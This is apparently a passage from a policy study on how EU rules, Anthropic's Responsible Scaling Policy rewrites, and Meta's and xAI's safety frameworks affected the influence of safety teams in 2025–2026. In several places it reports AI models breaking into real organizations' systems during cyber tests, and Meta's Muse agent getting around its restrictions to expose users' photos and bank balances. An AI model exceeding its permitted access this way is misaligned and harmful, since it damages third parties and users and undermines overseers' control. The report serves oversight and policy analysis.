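Companies also have to find qualified outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5). They can proceed without them if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days (Measure 3.5). The rules for reports on pre-release tests are weaker. Evaluators should keep control over publication, but existing confidentiality agreements still apply (Measure 7.4).

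### Incident reports and risk culture

Under Measure 9.3, a company has to send the AI Office an initial report soon after it learns that its model was involved in a serious incident:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
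| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company has done about it. The company must also investigate the cause, including any safeguards that failed (Measure 9.2). Lawyers can file the report, but they would need technical staff to reconstruct what the model did.

Measure 8.3 asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". It lists indicators of one, such as letting staff challenge decisions, giving risk assessors enough independence, and surveying employees anonymously about whether they feel able to raise concerns. Another is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Because these are only indicators, a company could lack some of them and still claim to follow the measure. The non-retaliation indicator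 does not mention workers who go to the press.

### The signatures

Kroet (2025) reported that the first 26 signatories, announced by the Commission on 1 August 2025, included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta had not signed.

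In their public statements in July 2025, the companies gave different reasons:

- Anthropic said the Code supported transparency, safety and accountability.
- OpenAI combined the news of its signature with plans to expand in Europe.
- Google signed but worried that the Act and the Code would slow AI development there.
- Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry.
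- xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to the copyright rules and said other requirements would harm innovation.
- Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter covers the work of safety teams, so for them the partial signature matters as much as a full one. Four of the five frontier companies accepted the same safety commitments while the US federal government was pulling back from AI regulation. Meta refused to sign the Code but still has legal duties under the AI Act, and the AI Office can ask how it meets them.

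### What a signature shows

A company that signs the Code shows that it expects to be able to produce the required documents. This is a real commitment because the company must collect test results, assign responsibilities and answer questions about both. But the people who write the documents may have no power over a launch. METR (2025) based an outline on the Code that includes sections on allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. A good compliance department could fill in both without changing who makes decisions.

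OpenAI's conduct since signing has been mixed. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, which matches the Code's 20 business days. OpenAI may have been following the new standard, but METR's access began before the duties applied, and no public evidence shows that the Code determined its length. A year later, OpenAI could still bypass its Safety Advisory Group, and METR still needed the company's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither practice clearly breaks the Code, which shows that signatories do not have to give their safety staff or outside testers much authority.

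Signing the Code also did not ensure that a company could keep its models under control during tests. Google announced in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents, and they and Google had all signed the full Code. The same article quotes Hamish Hobbs, who directs AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as saying that "even staff at AI labs feel powerless" to control the pace of change. Hobbs does not work at a frontier company, so his remark is weaker evidence than a named employee's account would be.

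Signatories have also dealt differently with the Commission. In May 2026, a spokesman said OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that point, according to KFGO. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export-control orders. The orders may explain part of the difference between the companies, so that difference is not good evidence that Anthropic took the Code less seriously.

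### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

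The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). This could help a safety team more than the threat of a fine does, because an executive who overrules a tester now has reason to think officials may later ask the tester about it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm article on Mondaq, dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, gives the more plausible date of 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some of the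 requests covered training data and copyright, and others covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release.

By mid-October, the Commission had decided that the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the incidents was not enough, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and still lacked an overall picture (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

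According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the November questions also covered how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents. The companies' answers, which are not public, could show whether safety staff gained anything after the summer. The Commission had found no breach by mid-October, and in November Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possible next step.

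OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament complained that this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replied that it can act from the testing phase onward if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market. The Code is clearer, since its signatories promise to manage risks during development and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But if the Act does not cover testing, the Code cannot make up for that.

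Managers may also doubt that the Commission will use its powers. The AI Office had about 125 staff in October 2026, but the experts who drafted the safety chapter had wanted 200 people to implement the Act. Donald Trump had already threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google €890 million under a different law, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). So although the possible loss in the leverage argument is large, managers could still think a fine is unlikely.

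### Rising duties during the federal retreat

European duties grew while American federal ones shrank, which helps identify what causes safety teams to gain or lose influence. If binding rules in general strengthen safety teams, then work covered by the Code, most clearly dangerous-capability tests, model reports and incident response, should have kept its staff and time after 2024. Long-term research on controlling superintelligence had much less protection, so it could have shrunk even if managers took the AI Act seriously. If the work covered by the Code also lost staff and time, managers either did not fear EU enforcement or had stronger reasons to cut the work, such as competition.

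The Act's duties apply to Meta as well as to the signatories, so the Act can't easily explain differences between the frontier companies. Comparing Meta with the signatories would not isolate the Code's effect either, because the companies chose whether to sign. Those that already had safety frameworks and testing teams could sign more easily, and they might have treated their safety staff better even without the Code.

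The timing of companies' changes is a better test, though an imperfect one. Changes around August 2025 could reflect the new duties, but California was about to pass SB 53, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. By August 2026 the Commission could fine companies, but OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, so a company that gave its testers more time that autumn may have been responding to the Commission, the breach or both. Internal requests for testing time that cite Appendix 3.4, especially from before July 2026, would be much stronger evidence that the Code had given safety staff leverage.

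## Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety teams should have depended less on regulation for their influence than those at any other frontier company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety research as a central aim. In the leverage argument's terms, its managers should put a high value, *b*, on safety work for reasons unrelated to law. If Anthropic still weakened its commitments as the federal government retreated from regulation, either regulation mattered even at Anthropic or something else outweighed its leaders' convictions.

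The best evidence on regulation and the influence of safety teams is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company removed the policy's central promise, to stop if its safeguards were not ready, and cited the political climate as one of its reasons.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, and 11 others later adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy required Anthropic to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarized the 2023 promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

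Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. In a post that accompanied the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company explained that it had meant the policy to force it to treat safeguards as conditions for a launch, and to encourage rivals and lawmakers to copy it. Anthropic had also recognized that it probably could not build some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by states, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then. The later stages of the policy therefore depended on government action.

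### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the rewrite.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Models that can copy themselves and survive on their own now prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. Full tests are due every six months instead of every three. |
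| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs and splits the AI research threshold in two. Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. |

Anthropic released version 2.0 three weeks before the presidential election and gave practical reasons for it. The company said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) also keeps an online list of its lapses in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The lapses were small, but the company responded partly by loosening the rules it had broken.

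Version 2.2 was more awkwardly timed, because it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get around its safeguards than to steal it. That may be right, but Anthropic is not tightly bound by a standard if it can change the standard just before having to meet it.

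Even so, the policy seems to have given safeguards staff real standing. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to comply with ASL-3. It activated them four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, when no federal rule required them. This is the company's own account, but the product change is specific and customers could notice it. The change also matches the leverage argument's prediction for cases where *b* is large.

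### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Under the policy text, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company still has to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could do something like double the pace of AI progress:

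- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and wait if it can't, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then match their precautions, and wait until it does.

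These conditions leave out the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to have highly capable models, and only one of the rivals has strong safeguards. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. In April, Anthropic added a reminder that it could pause whenever it saw fit, but this does little to help a safety researcher who asks for a pause, because managers can still refuse.

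Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals targets that it will grade itself on rather than "hard commitments". It hopes to use them to push through work that requires sacrifices from several departments and can conflict with commercial priorities. By 2 April it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were easier than making a model safe enough to release.

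A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the benefits justify the risks. The company's experts draft the report and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, so outsiders can't tell whether the officer has a veto.

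Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create most of the danger anyway. In late April the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

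Some of these changes could help safety staff. Employees with ordinary clearance can read the full reports, so a researcher can see whether managers have described her results fairly. Anthropic also has less to lose from an alarming result, because under the old policy a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have halted the company's work. That gave everyone a reason to argue that the model had not crossed it.

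### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic was unusually direct about its reasons, which fall into three groups.

- **Competitors.** If one developer paused while others kept going, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.
- **Absent regulation.** The company cited "an anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".
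- **Scientific uncertainty.** Capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and newer models were available before such studies ended.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security requirements. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Such help is different from regulation, but both depend on a government that takes the danger seriously.

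The reasons overlap. A law requiring every developer to have the same safeguards would largely remove the worry about competitors. It could also specify who has to prove what when the evidence is ambiguous, though it could not resolve the biological questions themselves. Under its old promise, Anthropic had accepted the burden of proof. California, New York and the EU had already passed laws based partly on frameworks like Anthropic's, and the company counted these laws among its successes. However, they mostly require companies to publish and follow their own frameworks, so a rival can comply with much weaker safeguards.

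Anthropic's explanation is therefore direct evidence that the lack of federal rules contributed to a weaker policy. OpenAI had not mentioned federal policy when it revised its framework in April 2025. But a company that no longer wants to keep a promise has an interest in blaming the government. The timing also fits the growing abilities of Anthropic's models better than any event in Washington, where Trump had revoked Biden's order 13 months earlier. Anthropic said it wanted to change the policy before it reached the higher levels. On 10 February it had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

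GovAI, a research institute, concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, though it thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how rivals reacted. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right if Anthropic would never have paused alone. In that case, version 3.0 took away its safety staff's threat of a pause, which managers would not have carried out but which employees and lawmakers had treated as real for more than two years.

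### The Pentagon dispute

While Anthropic was loosening its general promise, it defended two specific limits on military use of its models. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In response, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the designation was the legal basis for the administration's plan to cut all ties with the company.

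The courts have disagreed so far:

- 26 March 2026: Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic and blocked the wider ban.
- 8 April: A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) described its judges as far more sympathetic to the government.
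- 27 August: Lin ruled that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation", as reported in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).
- 3 September: Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

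The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a different statute, and that case was before the Washington court, so Michael's statement does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon was defying Lin. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision as well.

The dispute differs from the revocation of Biden's order because the government punished a company for a position on safety. When a government withdraws a rule, *p* in the leverage inequality falls, and the legal reason for a safety measure can shrink to nothing but no further. A penalty adds a new cost. If managers think there is a probability *q* that the government will retaliate and expect to lose *G* if it does, they keep the measure only when

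*c* + *q* × *G* < *b* + *p* × *s* × *L*.

Even a company with strong convictions may give way if *G* is large enough. Anthropic did not give way, although the designation hindered its work with government clients. This supports the view that its leaders would accept lost business to keep some safety positions. Managers at other companies could also conclude from the dispute that such positions are bad for business.

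Anthropic's negotiation over surveillance and weapons limits is weaker evidence about the standing of its safety teams. The limits concerned what customers may do with a model, which the company handles separately from the scaling policy. Executives conducted the negotiation, and they could have held firm on these limits while overruling a researcher who wanted more time for tests.

### Two resignations

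Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0. In a public letter he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to act on one's values, and that people at the company faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

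Sharma's letter did not identify a decision, a launch or a manager. He did not say that anyone had refused his team computing power, as Jan Leike had said of his own team at OpenAI. He listed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism among the work he had helped put into use, which suggests that his team had some influence. He did not mention the scaling policy, so the letter's date is only weak evidence that he left because of the policy's rewrite.

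Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September. NDTV reported that he warned that AI could kill all humans, and that he quit before his equity vested. Giving up equity makes his fear more credible, especially at a company preparing to sell shares to the public. His warning is evidence of what he thought about AI, but it doesn't show who won arguments inside Anthropic, because he could have believed that the whole industry was too dangerous and still thought that his own managers listened to him.

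### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic's response to a safety failure is more informative. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. On 31 August, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error) for several weeks. It also moved roughly 150 engineers in response.

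These measures took time and staff, so they are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a policy document is. Anthropic also adopted them before there was any new federal rule. But the break-ins had exposed the company to lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, and lawyers could have asked for the same measures as safety researchers. The separate six-week training delay is easier to attribute to concern about safety, because Anthropic says no incident prompted it.

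The company still built stronger models. It finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express. The company had paused some environments while its main work continued.

### Amodei's essay and the embedded evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace of improvement so that safety work could catch up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI's parent company supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang,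 head of the chip designer Nvidia, opposed it.

Anthropic had begun the first step by 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encouraged staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

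Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than those Apollo Research received at OpenAI, and better than METR's own in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of that evaluation, although METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the better terms came from negotiation.

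Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, was reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report in October but needed the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators.

### A disputed threshold

METR published two studies of Anthropic on 5 November. They came from an 11-week investigation, not from the embedded team. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the investigation as separate from the September commitment.

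METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help rivals go faster.

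The result matters because the scaling policy sets a threshold at AI that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which means doubling the average rate for that period. The 1.9-fold increase is measured from the rate just before October 2025. If that rate was already 20% above the 2018–2024 average, the new rate is about 2.3 times the average, which is above the threshold. But if AI caused only two-thirds of the increase, its contribution would raise the rate to 1.6 times the earlier one, or about 1.9 times the average, which is just below the threshold.

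According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that the models' catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. McCandlish promised that "in the coming weeks" Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the policy.

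Under version 2.2, a finding that a model had crossed this kind of threshold would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards before continuing. Under version 3.0, such a finding requires an outside review if the public Risk Report is heavily redacted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the separate appendix on competitors. A safety researcher at Anthropic who agreed with Cotra could ask for that review, but to demand a halt under the policy, she would have to show that the company had a clear lead or that all its rivals had contained the risk.

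## Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety staff have left a fairly full public record of what they asked for and whether they got it. The record at Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind is thinner, and much of it concerns privacy, social media or military contracts rather than frontier safety. All three companies wrote more detailed safety frameworks while the US federal government was retreating from regulation, and parts of Meta's and xAI's frameworks closely follow Californian or European law. Evidence that their safety teams gained power over launches is much harder to find.

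### Meta's reviewers from 2023 to 2025

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, less than three weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The Information reported that most of the team moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support that work across the company.

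The team is a weak test of the leverage argument, although one might have expected a company that feared regulation to keep such a team that month. Much of its work concerned fairness, so it was closer to the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed than to a frontier safety team. It also had little power to lose. Business Insider had already reported that layoffs had left "a shell of a team" that had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before carrying out its plans.

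Meta published its first frontier safety framework on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The company had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before the politics changed, to publish one by the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it left launch decisions to a leadership team that Meta did not identify.

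Meanwhile, Meta was reducing human review of its other products. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and integrity reviews, which check new features on services such as Instagram for possible harm. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones, but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety. That October, Business Insider reported, citing an internal memo, that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk review organization because automated checks had replaced some of the manual work.

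Most of these reviewers were compliance staff, so their losses are weak evidence about the people who test Meta's models for dangerous capabilities. According to NPR, Meta told employees that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act regulates large platforms. Meta seems to have been more cautious about changing its procedures where a law was in force.

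### Who can stop a launch at Meta

Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026 and released it with Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta had created this division in 2025 under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous".

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is more specific about who decides, though not entirely consistent. In one passage, the chief AI officer "or" the director of alignment and risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a model, but in another, deployment needs the chief AI officer's approval. As chief AI officer, Wang can therefore block a launch. The director can demand more work, but Wang supervises the director and could presumably overrule the demand.

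Wang also runs the division that builds the models, which gives him an interest in releasing them. Under the EU Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, an executive with no responsibility for research or products would monitor his handling of risk. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework gives it no explicit role in approving individual models.

Other changes could help safety staff. Wang must make sure that the director has enough people, money and computing power for state-of-the-art risk work, though Meta sets no amounts. The company also promises to publish how much time and what access its evaluators had. If it does so consistently, outsiders can follow testing time at Meta without the leaks they have had to rely on at OpenAI.

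The rewrite made some commitments stricter and others looser. Meta added loss of control to the risks it tracks, and lowered its main test for dangerous models from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. In 2025, Meta had promised to stop developing a model at its critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk, but the introduction to the new version replaces that explicit promise with a reference to a list of measures. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

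California's SB 53, which had taken effect three months earlier, probably influenced the text. The law protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, and Meta uses the same phrase for its planned internal reporting procedure. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, and Meta now promises such summaries to "relevant authorities". Meta was adding commitments during the federal retreat, apparently because California required them.

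Meta first put the new rules to serious use in July. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the updated model reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied. Meta then judged that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. The company's preparedness, alignment and security teams wrote the report, so safety staff had at least produced a finding that managers had to address before launch. No public evidence shows whether those teams considered the safeguards sufficient from the start or had to argue for them.

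### The delay of Muse

On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Muse is an agent that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its user. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), which reproduces his post, mistakenly describes it as an advanced model. Meta had already released a separate model, Muse Spark, in April.

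Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company put off the agent's release in April to make it more secure, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). It launched on 8 September. The delay of about five months was a sacrifice, because Meta was counting on the agent to help earn back AI infrastructure spending that it expected to exceed $130 billion that year. But Shah and Meta's chief executive gave the public explanation. Neither identified a safety team that had asked for the delay, and the work they described was mainly to protect users' data and accounts.

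Shah said the extra time had allowed the agent to "hit the minimum bar". In the week of the launch, an employee reported that the agent had got around its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos. By November, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Reuters had seen more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behavior, including messages that showed employees bank balances that weren't theirs. Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said the agent had invented many of the apparent leaks. Meta employees could evidently raise problems with the team building Muse, but they couldn't keep the product off the market until the team had solved them.

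Zuckerberg gave two reasons why companies would act safely without an agreement to slow down. People won't use agents that disobey them, and companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. In the leverage inequality, the first reason belongs to *b*, the value of safety work apart from law. The second is legal, but the liability could come from ordinary lawsuits without any new AI statute. If his account is right, Meta's delay needed neither federal regulation nor the prospect of it. But he was arguing against an industry-wide slowdown, and presenting the delay as proof that companies could restrain themselves helped his argument.

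### xAI's framework and the law

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. There is almost no public evidence of how much power its safety staff had during the momentum period. Musk supported SB 1047, and xAI joined the Seoul promise to publish a framework. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 still had placeholders for several limits (xAI, 2025). The limit for a test of practical virology was "X%", with 15% as an example. The company promised a revised version within three months but missed that deadline.

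In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted the omission with Musk's years of warnings about AI. xAI published a model card and a finished framework about six weeks after launch, so early users had to decide whether to use the model without them.

In its August framework, xAI made two numerical promises: its models would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and they would lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they know. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the document did very little to reduce risk. A commenter on the post objected that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with the danger of a misaligned model.

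Even these limits were not firm, because xAI (2025) allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. It gave the reasonable example of a model that could help attackers but that xAI would give only to trusted defenders. However, the clause did not limit exceptions to such cases or specify who could grant them.

xAI revised the document twice more, and each version appeared shortly before or after a legal deadline or a deadline it had accepted voluntarily.

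| Version | What xAI wrote | Nearby deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A draft with placeholder limits | The Paris summit, by which companies had promised frameworks |
| August 2025 | Two numerical limits for release | EU duties for general-purpose models begin on 2 August |
| December 2025 | A new title and a statement of compliance with SB 53 | SB 53 takes effect on 1 January 2026 |
| June 2026 | The four risk categories of the EU Code, and no numerical limits | EU fines become possible on 2 August |

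The last two matches are probably not coincidences. xAI (2025) cited the Californian law at the start of its December version, two days before the law took effect. In June, xAI (2026) credited its terminology to the Code, whose safety chapter it had signed. State and European rules shaped what the company published while the federal government was opposing regulation.

They did not lead xAI to identify anyone, on its safety staff or elsewhere, who could stop a launch. The August version assigns risks to "risk owners" without naming them or their positions. The June version makes acceptable risk a condition of development and release, but doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. Its governance section is a single short paragraph about meeting applicable laws and reviewing compliance.

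### Former employees' accounts of xAI

In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), two former employees described how launches worked in practice. One, who left early in 2026, said xAI had let its safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. He called safety "a dead org". The other said engineers sent changes straight to the public product, for a long time without any human review, and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship.

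Both spoke anonymously and had left a company they were unhappy with, so their accounts need support, and other evidence provides some. Musk published a new organization chart that did not include a safety team. CNN had reported in January that three people who led parts of xAI's safety work had recently left, though they gave no reasons. When critics asked about the missing team, Musk answered that everyone's job was safety, a reply that gave MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) its title. He was defending the lack of a separate safety department rather than denying it.

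Musk's answer is a version of the argument for embedded safety staff, but such staff still need someone independent of the launch who can stop it. According to Field's first source, xAI settled many release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. An engineer who objected there would have been contradicting the owner in front of the whole company.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him over such objections. According to The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026), he says he complained repeatedly about safety and was fired in September 2025, before he could present his concerns to xAI's leaders. In August, xAI had written that employees could anonymously report breaches of its framework and would be protected from retaliation. No court has established why Kim was fired.

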